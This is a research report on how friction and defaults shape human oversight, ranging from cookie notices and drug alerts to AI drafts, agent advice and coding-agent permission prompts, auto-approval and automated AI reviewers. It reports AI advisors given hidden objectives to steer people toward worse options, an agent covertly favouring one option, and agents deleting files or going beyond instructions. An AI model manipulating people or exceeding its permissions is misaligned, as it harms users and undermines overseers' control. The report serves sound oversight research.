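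Among visitors who either accepted or rejected all the cookies, 84 percent accepted when the boxes were already ticked, and 0.2 percent (two out of 1,239) accepted when the boxes were empty. A company that supplies consent notices gave the researchers records of about 3 million decisions on some 2,000 other sites, where the corresponding figures were 99 percent and 6 percent. Those sites had chosen their own designs, so the comparison isn't randomised, but it suggests that the shopping website was not an outlier.

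Utz and colleagues note that people who wanted to decline cookies were willing to make five or six extra clicks to do so, but this is true of a minority. Among roughly equal numbers of people who saw each version, about 230 cleared all the category boxes when these were already ticked, whereas more than 1,200 submitted a refusal when the boxes were empty. Most of those who submitted empty boxes probably wanted to get rid of the notice and would have accepted just as readily. When the notice offered one-click Accept and Decline buttons, more people accepted than declined. Extra clicks therefore had a large effect on visitors without a firm opinion and much less on those who had one.

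Prominence also affected responses when the number of clicks stayed the same. On a notice with only an Accept button, 51 percent of mobile visitors pressed it when it was highlighted, and 39 percent when it was a plain text link. On desktop computers, the figures were 27 and 21 percent. In a separate experiment, 37 percent of visitors responded to a notice at the bottom left of the screen, and 3 percent to a bar across the top. Some of the 22-point effect in the browser-extension study may therefore come from what people noticed rather than the effort required.

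Visitors were often wrong or unsure about what would happen if they refused. Utz and colleagues asked them what they expected after clicking Decline. Of the 94 who answered, 28 expected to lose access to the website and another 17 thought parts of it would stop working. Only a tiny fraction of visitors took part, so the proportions are rough. But the answers show that people can expect a penalty for choosing an option even when it takes one click and has no penalty. People may feel the same about refusing an AI agent's request if they don't know whether the agent will try another approach or give up.

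### When overriding the software is the easy option

Doctors in many hospitals order drugs through software that checks each order and warns them about problems, such as two drugs that interact badly. Here the asymmetry is usually reversed, and overriding the software takes less work than accepting its output. The doctor has already chosen a drug when the warning appears, so dismissing the warning, often with a click or two, lets the order go through. Following it means cancelling the order, choosing another treatment and entering it.

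Extensive research has shown that clinicians ignore many of these alerts, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary on a US government website about patient safety. The ease of dismissing alerts is only part of the reason. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, point to the number of alerts, which can lead doctors to dismiss important warnings along with unimportant ones. In the cost model, too, checking is less worthwhile when few alerts matter, as it is with drafts from a very accurate AI. Unlike with drafts, though, the easiest thing for people who stop reading alerts is to carry on with their own decision.

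Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested the effect of making a hospital alert hard to override. The alert covered orders combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can interact dangerously with it. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, reports that the researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to two groups. In one group, a nearly absolute block kept clinicians from ordering the two drugs together unless they took extra steps, usually a call to the pharmacy. The other group kept the existing system, which relied on pharmacists to intervene.

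The clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs, and 342 of these triggered an alert. The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, which happened after 57.2 percent of alerts in the group with the block and 13.5 percent in the other group. After six months, the university's ethics board stopped the trial because four patients in the group with the block had received treatment late.

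This is the most direct evidence from these trials about the effect of making overrides take more effort, which the maze experiments barely tested. The added effort made clinicians about four times as likely to go along with the software. Part of the effect may come from the block's message that the combination was serious, but the delays suggest that effort mattered too. The model predicts such delays when overriding takes more effort than it seems to be worth. Four delays is also a high number for so few alerts, more than one in a hundred even if all 342 alerts had occurred in the group with the block.

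The trial's measure of success could not have revealed this problem, because it recorded whether clinicians complied, even when they gave up orders the patient needed. The results also concern a single pair of drugs in one city. Research on alerts varies in quality. The systematic review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 13 randomised trials. In only two of them did the researchers conceal which group the next participant would join, a basic protection against biased assignment.

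### Asking for a reason

A milder way to discourage an action is to ask people to explain it. Daniella Meeker and colleagues (2016) tried this with antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections that the drugs don't help. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the protocol for their trial, argues that many doctors who prescribe these drugs already know the guidelines, in which case more education would achieve little. According to MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the trial involved 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles.

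The researchers randomly assigned whole practices to any combination of three changes, or to none. In the first, the software displayed suggestions for other treatments when a doctor entered an antibiotic. In the second, it prompted the doctor for a written justification. In the third, doctors were shown how their prescribing compared with their peers'.

*How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, a review, describes how the request for a justification worked in an earlier pilot. A prompt summarised the guidelines and asked the doctor to type a reason for prescribing an antibiotic, which other clinicians could see in the patient's record. A doctor who left the box empty could still prescribe, but the record would then show that no justification was given. Cancelling the antibiotic required no explanation. The prompt therefore added very little work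 for a doctor willing to leave the box empty, and the main deterrent was embarrassment.

Over 18 months, inappropriate antibiotic prescribing fell from 23 to 5 percent in practices that had to give a justification, as Balbi reports in *Interventions Cut Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing*. Prescribing also dropped sharply in the practices with none of the three changes, so most of this fall had other causes. The justification requirement itself reduced inappropriate prescribing by 7.0 percentage points (confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1), according to the review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*. The comparison with peers reduced it by 5.2 points. Meeker and colleagues considered these effects clinically significant, partly because the doctors in the control group had volunteered, knew the researchers were monitoring them and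 prescribed relatively few antibiotics to begin with.

In the pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell and colleagues, 2016), prescribing for the same kind of infection fell from 24.7 to 5.2 percent, but the fall was not significantly linked to any of the three changes. The odds ratio was 0.98, with an interval from 0.42 to 2.29, so the pilot was too small to exclude either a large benefit or a large increase in prescribing. Both studies show the risk of judging a new prompt by comparing behaviour before and after its introduction. Without a control group in the main trial, the justification would have seemed to cut prescribing by 18 points instead of 7.

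Suggesting other treatments made the better choice easier instead of making the worse one more awkward, as the request for a reason did. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 22 to 6 percent in practices that received the suggestions, but the trial's conclusions attribute a reduction only to the request for a reason and the comparison with peers. The result for suggestions is best read as inconclusive, since the unadjusted fall was nearly as large as those for the other two interventions.

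These trials bear on the Home Office's IPIC tool, which asks caseworkers to explain some rejections of its recommendations but no acceptances. Meeker and colleagues asked doctors to give a reason for the choice the trial was meant to discourage, and doctors made that choice less often. Asking only people who disagree with the software for reasons should push them towards agreement, whatever the purpose of the request. The push may be weaker with a drop-down menu than with a written statement that colleagues can read.

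### From fixed defaults to AI outputs

The trials measured the effect of a default by assigning it at random. A lottery decided whether a Roshan employee started at 0 or 5 percent, so the starting rate didn't depend on the employee's preferences, and any tendency to keep it came from the default. AI systems, by contrast, fit their outputs to the user's request. If people accept 90 percent of the drafts they receive, it may be because 90 percent of the drafts are good. Acceptance rates alone therefore can't separate the quality of the drafts from the friction of overriding them. To do that, an experiment has to vary the effort of overriding while keeping the drafts the same, or insert errors at random and count how many people accept.

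Tailoring a default may also make people less likely to reject it. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that a fixed default is likely to have less effect when people want different things, because more of them have a reason to opt out, and they mention tailoring defaults to individuals as a possible remedy. An AI draft is similar to a tailored default. Fewer users will disagree with it, and those who do may disagree with only one sentence in an otherwise suitable text, which is easier to overlook than a wrong savings rate.

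An AI recommendation also differs from a ticked box on a consent notice because it is advice and often comes with an explanation. Blumenstock and colleagues took care to stop employees from seeing their starting rate as advice. Since defaults that looked like recommendations had larger effects in the meta-analysis, AI outputs may influence people more than the average default does. A good explanation can counter this by making errors easier to find, as the highlighted routes did in the hardest mazes.

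In the savings and cookie trials, the alternative already existed as another rate or another button. Somebody who rejects an AI draft usually has to write a replacement, which takes far more work than the extra click that changed so many answers about cookies. A doctor who follows a drug alert and has to find another treatment is in a more similar position, and most doctors with the ordinary system did not follow the alert. But few people care much about cookies, and people may put more effort into overriding an AI when the result matters to them, as visitors with firm views about tracking did with the consent banners.

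Permission prompts from AI agents are probably the closest match to these older designs because, like consent notices, they interrupt people repeatedly. The consent trials give good reason to expect more approvals if a coding agent moved its refusal option to a second screen. The trials can't be used to estimate how many of the extra approvals would be mistakes, because a choice about cookies has no correct answer.

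## Experiments with AI drafts, recommendations and permission requests

Researchers can test how readily people accept AI outputs by planting an error and seeing who corrects it. They can also randomly choose which of two reasonable options an AI recommends and count how many people choose that option. Few researchers also vary how much effort it takes to override the AI.

### Drafts with planted errors

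Many doctors answer patients' written questions through a website called a patient portal, and some hospitals now use AI to draft the replies. In 2025, Biro and colleagues ran a simulation to test whether doctors would correct errors in such drafts. The participants were 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians. Each doctor saw 18 patient messages, all with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

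On average, the doctors left the error in two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. A doctor could still edit a draft without correcting its error, for example by rewording the greeting but not the wrong advice.

In a survey, 90 percent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75 percent that they were safe to use and 70 percent that they were accurate, although 22 percent of the drafts were faulty. In terms of the cost model, the doctors seem to have underestimated *p*, the chance that an output is wrong. With the times and losses from the office example, checking is well worth the effort at a 22 percent error rate, even for someone who catches only one error in three.

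The simulation can't show whether the doctors skimmed the drafts or read them carefully and still missed the errors. No real patient would suffer from a bad reply, so the doctors may have taken less care than usual. They also all worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show how many mistakes they would have made writing from scratch.

*For the record*, a review of AI tools that draft clinical notes from recorded consultations, explains that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. A missing warning is therefore harder to notice than a wrong dose, which appears in the text. The review also gives a rare measurement of editing effort. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, which probably includes time spent checking the note as well as changing it. Accepting a note also took some work, because most of the products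 in one comparison required clinicians to copy and paste the text into the patient's record.

Human checking can still remove most errors in some settings. The same review reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. Misheard words are probably easier to catch than fluent but wrong advice, because they often make no sense in their sentence.

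Doctors at work can also ignore a draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, published between 2023 and 2025. In real-world pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them before sending. The drafts tended to be longer than doctors' own replies and did not consistently save time. Ignoring the draft and writing a reply takes about as much work as it did before the AI arrived, so this way of overriding involves no sludge. The high acceptance of errors in the simulation therefore doesn't mean that doctors accept most drafts in practice.

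People seem to do better with shorter outputs. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts reviewed software-suggested labels for terms in medical text and could accept each one with a click. When the software had picked out the right words but given them the wrong label, the median user accepted 17 percent of these labels unchanged. Many of these mistakes looked like snap judgements based on a label's name. For example, ten users accepted "persistence" for a patient with a persistent cough, although the labelling system defined it as mental perseverance.

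One user accepted 8 percent of the wrong labels and another accepted 58 percent. The paper suggests that one-click acceptance may explain the difference. That is plausible, because when accepting takes a single click, each person decides how much to read first. But testing it would require a comparison group for whom accepting took more work.

### An agent that favours one option

A doctor who misses a planted error may not have seen it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) studied choices in which neither option was an error. They asked 50 analysts experienced in estimating cause and effect from data to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, the coding agent described earlier.

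Along the way they had to make four decisions about method, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with both options for each:

- Measure success by crop yield per hectare, or by yield relative to operating cost.
- Compare farms by adjusting for differences in their levels, or by how much each group changed over time.
- Assess the programme for all the cooperative's members, or only for the farms that enrolled.
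- Give every farm equal weight, or weight farms by how much they produce.

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, but the analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, leave the data alone and change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a report by the German AI website KIberblick.

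The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Because the coin flip was independent of the analysts' preferences, the difference must come from the agent. Unlike the Roshan employees, who knew that a lottery had set their savings rate, the analysts had good reason to think that the option was the agent's best judgement.

Choosing the other option probably took little work. An analyst who wanted yield per hectare could say so in one typed sentence, and a coding agent would normally rewrite the calculation. This is inferred from how such agents work, not measured in the trial. If it is right, typing effort explains very little of the result, and the main causes must be persuasion, the effort of judgement, or both.

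When analysts had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other, they switched 60 percent of the time. They could have kept their choice with a short reply, so the agent's arguments probably convinced many of them, though some may have switched to avoid an argument. In other cases, the analysts barely engaged with the decision. The agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77 percent of decisions, and in 39 percent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent expert might choose differently, so analysts who wanted the case for the other option usually had to ask for it or work it out themselves.

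Following the agent on any single decision was also reasonable, because both options were defensible and, under the cost model, people have a reason to check an output only if it might be wrong. But the effects of these decisions accumulated. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips about method alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the analysts' final recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common answer. The agent's preference about the recommendation itself had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069).

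The analysts rarely acknowledged this influence. Asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. In this trial, an analyst's signature on the report would have been poor evidence that the analyst had made the decisions that mattered. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts still make those decisions when they hand work to an agent.

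Several features of the trial may have increased the agent's influence. The agent was instructed to take a side, it advised on a single task with made-up data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Almost a third had two years' experience or less in data analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. However, an agent without instructions to take a side wasn't neutral either, and in a separate test it picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If many analysts use the same agent and defer to it as often as those in the trial did, they will tend to make the same choices, and comparing their studies won't reveal the pattern.

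Analysts who know the subject may check more. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while they used an AI agent to complete a data science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, even though this meant completing less. This fits the cost model, in which a person who is better at finding errors gets more from each check. But participants chose how much to delegate, and there were only 20 of them, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

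### Advice that changes people's preferences

People's preferences can shift even when they have nothing to edit or refuse. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues published an experiment in September 2026 in which 233 participants rated options in everyday decisions before and after consulting an AI advisor. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the design. Some decisions were about money, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others were about personal problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, and one was clearly the best for the situation.

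One advisor was neutral, a second had a hidden objective to promote one of the worse options, and a third had the same objective and a set of established influence tactics. The two biased advisors raised the odds that participants would prefer the worse option roughly five to eight times. The shift reached 38 percentage points for decisions about money and 20 points for personal problems. Between 76 and 87 percent of participants nevertheless called these advisors helpful.

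Participants could presumably raise or lower a rating with the same effort, so the effort of responding can't explain why the ratings moved towards the worse options. Checking the advice was harder, because some of the bad options were products that didn't exist, and participants could hardly discover this from the conversation alone. The experiment is therefore good evidence of persuasion, and the difficulty of checking may also have contributed to the result. However, the advisors had instructions to mislead, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary AI advice.

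### The same mark from an AI and from a colleague

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece would be more suspicious of a recommendation if they were told it came from an AI. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10. The student deserved 8 in half the cases and 2 in the other half. The researchers randomly labelled the mark as coming from either a human colleague or an AI. The teachers then typed the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

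The main measure was the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away. Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. Their marks were on average 1.6 points from the fair one, compared with 1.4 points when they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the AI label increased the distance by 0.3 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 0.5), or 22 percent.

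When the original mark was too lenient, the average distance was slightly smaller with the AI label, at about 1.8 points compared with 1.9. Teachers being more suspicious of an AI could explain this difference, but it could easily be due to chance. The title of Monash University's press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, fits the results for harsh marks but not for lenient ones.

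Goulas and colleagues also asked the teachers to rate the grader. In the lenient case, teachers rated the AI lower on qualities such as ability and fairness, and lower ratings went with larger corrections. This suggests that distrust of an AI can lead experts to intervene more, even though the overall difference was not significant. The explanation for the harsh marks is less convincing. The paper attributes about 73 percent of the effect to the AI's perceived ability, but it also reports that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both cases. Teachers gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so their decision may have influenced the ratings rather than the other way round.

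For the question of effort, the more important result is that large errors remained under both labels. Keeping the 5 saved almost no work, because everyone had to type a number. Checking was also easy, because a list showed which of the student's five answers were right. Teachers' marks still fell well short of the fair mark on average, which suggests that the 5 acted as a reference point. The stakes were low, since no real student's mark depended on the answer and the researchers offered only a €0.50 charity donation for each completed survey. But low stakes can't explain the difference between the two labels, because they were equally low for both.

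The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues provides stronger evidence of distrust. Participants gave the AI too little weight, and an important reason was overconfidence in their own information. People don't always defer to AI or always distrust it, and they can do either when accepting and overriding take about the same effort.

### One dangerous command among many

A person may see a draft or recommendation only once, but the same kind of permission prompt can appear dozens of times in an afternoon. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command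 never ran, even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the dangerous command. About 17 percent of those who saw it early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Real users of Claude Code refuse around 3 percent of all permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands about that often, they were barely distinguishing the dangerous command from harmless ones after 50 prompts.

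The decline looks like habituation. Pressing No takes the same effort on the sixtieth prompt as on the first, so that effort can't explain the decline. The testers may have grown tired of reading commands. They had also seen dozens of prompts without incident, which gave them some reason to think the next one would be harmless too.

Anthropic doesn't say that it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. Testers who approve everything quickly are likely to get through more prompts, so those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Some of the fall from 17 to 5 percent could therefore reflect differences between people rather than declining attention.

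The test environment could have affected the results in either direction. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, which gave them less reason to check than a developer has at work. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic published the results when it announced that auto mode, which uses an AI reviewer, would become the default for most subscribers, and used them to support that decision. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. A full comparison would also need to count how many harmless commands each side refused.

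The experiment shows that people very often approve dangerous commands under these conditions. It can't show how much of this is due to friction asymmetry, because refusing took the same effort for everyone. Some testers may have noticed the danger and approved anyway to avoid a stalled task, while others may never have read the command. Making refusal easier might help the first group but would not help the second.

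### Making corrections more work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues varied the effort of overriding in *Bias in the Loop* (2025). They recruited 2,784 adults in the United States online and asked them to find figures for carbon dioxide emissions in tables from company reports. Participants saw a suggested figure for each of ten tables and had to decide whether it was right. The researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong.

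Some participants were randomly assigned to supply a correction whenever they flagged a suggestion as wrong. They were more likely to accept wrong suggestions than participants who did not have to supply corrections. Beck and colleagues had predicted this from survey research showing that people sometimes give false answers when a truthful one would lead to more questions.

As in the hospital trial of the hard-to-override drug alert, adding work to one option moved people to the other.

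The cost model may explain this. A paid online worker loses little if a company's emissions figure is wrong, so *L* is small and even a small override cost can outweigh it. The worker may then leave a known error uncorrected, or may stop looking for errors because finding one creates more work. Beck and colleagues report that participants who had to supply corrections were less engaged, which fits the second possibility but doesn't exclude the first.

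Offering some participants a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect, which is harder to explain in this way because the bonus should have made errors more costly to them. In the maze experiments, a larger bonus did reduce overreliance. The payments may have been too different to compare, or people may respond more to immediate work than to a later reward.

Effort influenced the results, but the strongest predictor of how well participants did was their attitude to AI and automation, which they had reported in a survey a week before the task. Sceptical participants caught more errors, while those who favoured automation accepted more of them. But researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so sceptical people may also differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

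The table compares the experiments by what differed between groups and what a participant had to do to override the AI.

| Experiment | What differed between groups | What overriding involved |
|---|---|---|
| Patient messages (Biro and colleagues) | No comparison groups | Editing the draft |
| Farm programme (Herdağdelen and colleagues) | Which option the agent favoured | Probably one sentence to the agent |
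| Everyday decisions (Sabour and colleagues) | The advisor's hidden objective | Giving a different rating |
| School marks (Goulas and colleagues) | The label on the mark and the direction of the error | Typing a different number |
| Permission prompts (Anthropic) | How many prompts came first, apparently not at random | Refusing and finding another way to continue |
| Emissions figures (Beck and colleagues) | Whether flagging an error meant correcting it, along with early accuracy and a bonus | Flagging the error, with or without a correction |

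Only the emissions experiment isolates the effect of the effort needed to override. The farm, advice and marking experiments isolate the influence of the AI's recommendation or of the AI label, which can be strong even when disagreeing takes little or no extra work. The studies of patient messages and permission prompts show how often people accept bad outputs but can't separate the reasons they do so.

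An experiment could fairly easily test whether people approve dangerous commands because refusing stalls the task or because they don't read the permission prompts. Every tester would see the same dangerous command at a randomly chosen point. For half of them, refusing would stop the task until they typed new instructions, while for the other half, the agent would respond to a refusal by immediately proposing a safer way to continue. If both groups approved the command equally often, the stalled task would not be the main reason for the approvals, and the testers would probably not be reading the prompts.

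## Usage records from coding agents

Companies that make coding agents can count how users answer permission prompts as they work. Unlike the experiments, these records describe people with real projects to lose, but nobody randomly assigned them to different conditions, and the companies decide which figures to publish.

### Prompts and plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent submits. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the prompt approval rate at 93 percent. Neither account explains how the company calculated its figure, so the increase may not reflect a change in behaviour.

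Users reject plans 13 times as often as single actions. The effort of refusing can't explain this difference, because refusing a command takes one keystroke, while a useful refusal of a plan takes a written objection. If effort were the main influence, users would reject plans less often than single actions.

One likely reason is that plans are easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 review of how agents ask for approval, found that plans and previews of file changes give people the most information, and that raw one-line commands, which most prompts contain, give the least. A prompt may name a script without showing what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them.

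A plan also appears once, before the work starts, whereas prompts can interrupt the same task dozens of times. Reading the plan may save hours of misdirected work, and changing it discards no completed work. In the cost model, the loss *L* is large compared with the checking cost *v*.

Plans probably also need changing more often, because even a sensible plan can differ from what the user had in mind, while a harmless command gives the user little to object to. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common answers were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent). Only 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive command. Many of the 39 percent may also be revision requests from people who broadly liked the plan.

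However, approving plans can't replace checking actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a command. An agent following a sound plan to tidy up a database can still delete the wrong table.

Users of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approve permission prompts about as often as users of Claude Code. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, analysed one week of interactive sessions in the command-line version. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8 percent of tool calls (single steps such as editing a file or running a test), and users approved 97.1 percent of the requests. At those rates, 1,000 tool calls produce about 158 prompts and four or five refusals. In 13.4 percent of sessions, approval prompts were off from the start.

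### How users remove the prompts

Many users of Claude Code have also reduced the number of prompts they see. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. The figure was 62 percent when it included people who had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or had used the mode that bypasses permissions. Some of the written rules allowed any command, and many more allowed every command that runs a Python or JavaScript program, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends only for isolated containers and virtual machines.

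*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff who used Codex, the company's coding agent, had allowed every command beginning with the word "python".

A standing approval rule makes acceptance the default, because the action goes ahead if the user does nothing. Accepting takes no effort, while the user has to notice the action to override it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists automatic approval as a factor in 80 of its 290 cases. That figure doesn't measure the risk of automatic approval, because the sample contains only cases in which something went wrong.

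The prompts may have been sludge that users were right to remove, since most actions are low-risk. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an AI model classified nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, and judged only 0.8 percent irreversible. The cost model also predicts that checking every action isn't worthwhile when errors are rare or easy to undo.

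A user who clicks "don't ask again" on the fortieth prompt may just be tired. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed 115 others, and concluded that permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. About a third of the respondents who answered questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time.

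Rules people write in advance may not work well either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants' own rules blocked fewer actions that went beyond the agent's instructions than approving each action individually or using an AI reviewer did. They had set most of their rules to "ask", which deferred the decision until the action came up, and then approved most of the actions that overstepped.

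Experienced users of Claude Code rely on automatic approval more than beginners do. In the February 2026 analysis, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

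This is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. People who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the beginning. Anthropic acknowledges that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It also acknowledges that manual approval was the default at the time, so the rise in automatic approval partly reflects people changing a setting they had never chosen. Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of oversight. The most common reason for them, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, but another 17 percent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote of the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". If their turns contain more actions, the rate of interruptions per action may not have risen.

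The survey by Wu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that people make up for the missing approvals. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also said they more often approved actions without close review, in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action tested. They were no more likely to report using other safeguards. The answers were self-reported, and the volunteers who gave them were not a representative sample.

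### What an approval rate cannot show

Anthropic takes the 97 percent approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate alone doesn't prove it. If 10 of every 1,000 prompts ask permission for something dangerous, users who refuse 3 percent of prompts refuse 30 of the 1,000, and those 30 could include all 10 dangerous requests or none.

| User | Dangerous requests refused (of 10) | Harmless requests refused (of 990) | Approval rate |
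|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every danger but is overcautious | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Misses every danger | 0 | 30 | 97% |
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99% |

The user who makes no mistakes has the highest approval rate of the three. Refusing more prompts would make the second user safer only if the extra refusals fell on requests that should be refused. A reviewer can approve most requests and still check them effectively when nearly all of them are harmless. The automated reviewer that OpenAI built for Codex approves around 99 percent of requests, yet it refused 90 percent of the test cases in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions.

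The 39 percent rejection rate for plans has the same limitation. It shows that people engage with plans, but some rejected plans may have been fine and some approved ones faulty.

We can only measure how well people check requests if we know which ones were dangerous. Anthropic knew this in its experiment with paid testers because it had planted a dangerous command. A user who did as badly as those testers would catch one or two of the ten dangers in the example above, though people may take more care with their own projects.

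Surveys give a rough idea of how much people read before approving requests. Of the 107 respondents who answered questions about this for Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. 76.6 percent said they took more care when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges. If these answers are accurate, an overall approval rate understates the care people take over the requests that matter most.

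Wu and colleagues found that 64 percent of their respondents often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Respondents were most careful about letting the agent read passwords and other sensitive files, but 21 percent often approved even that without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not clearly more careful about its actions. Of these developers, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. A careful code review might not reveal that the agent deleted a file, because the deletion may leave no trace in the finished code.

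Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands. This fits the idea that people check more when they have something readable to check, although careful people may also be more likely to look at such comparisons.

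### Replacing prompts with an automated check

Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon have all responded by letting an AI model answer most of the prompts. They use similar designs, in which fixed rules handle routine actions, such as reading files, and a second model reviews the rest before they run. Kiro's version, called "Approve for me", runs actions the model classifies as safe, blocks those it classifies as unsafe, and refers any it can't classify to the user. Unlike auto mode in Claude Code, it is off by default.

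The model that reviews actions in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not persuade the reviewing model to make a bad decision. Human approvers have no such protection, and in the farming experiment the agent's arguments swayed many of the analysts.

An automated refusal also requires less effort from the user than a manual one, because the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach on its own. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of its refusals in internal use. Claude Code and Kiro go back to asking the user after three blocks in a row.

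According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with the automated reviewer than without it. During one week of use inside Amazon, Kiro's rules settled around 70 percent of actions and the model reviewed the rest, passing about 2 percent of those to the user, or roughly six prompts per 1,000 actions. Kiro's users at large had earlier received about 158 prompts per 1,000 tool calls, though Amazon's staff may have had different settings and tasks.

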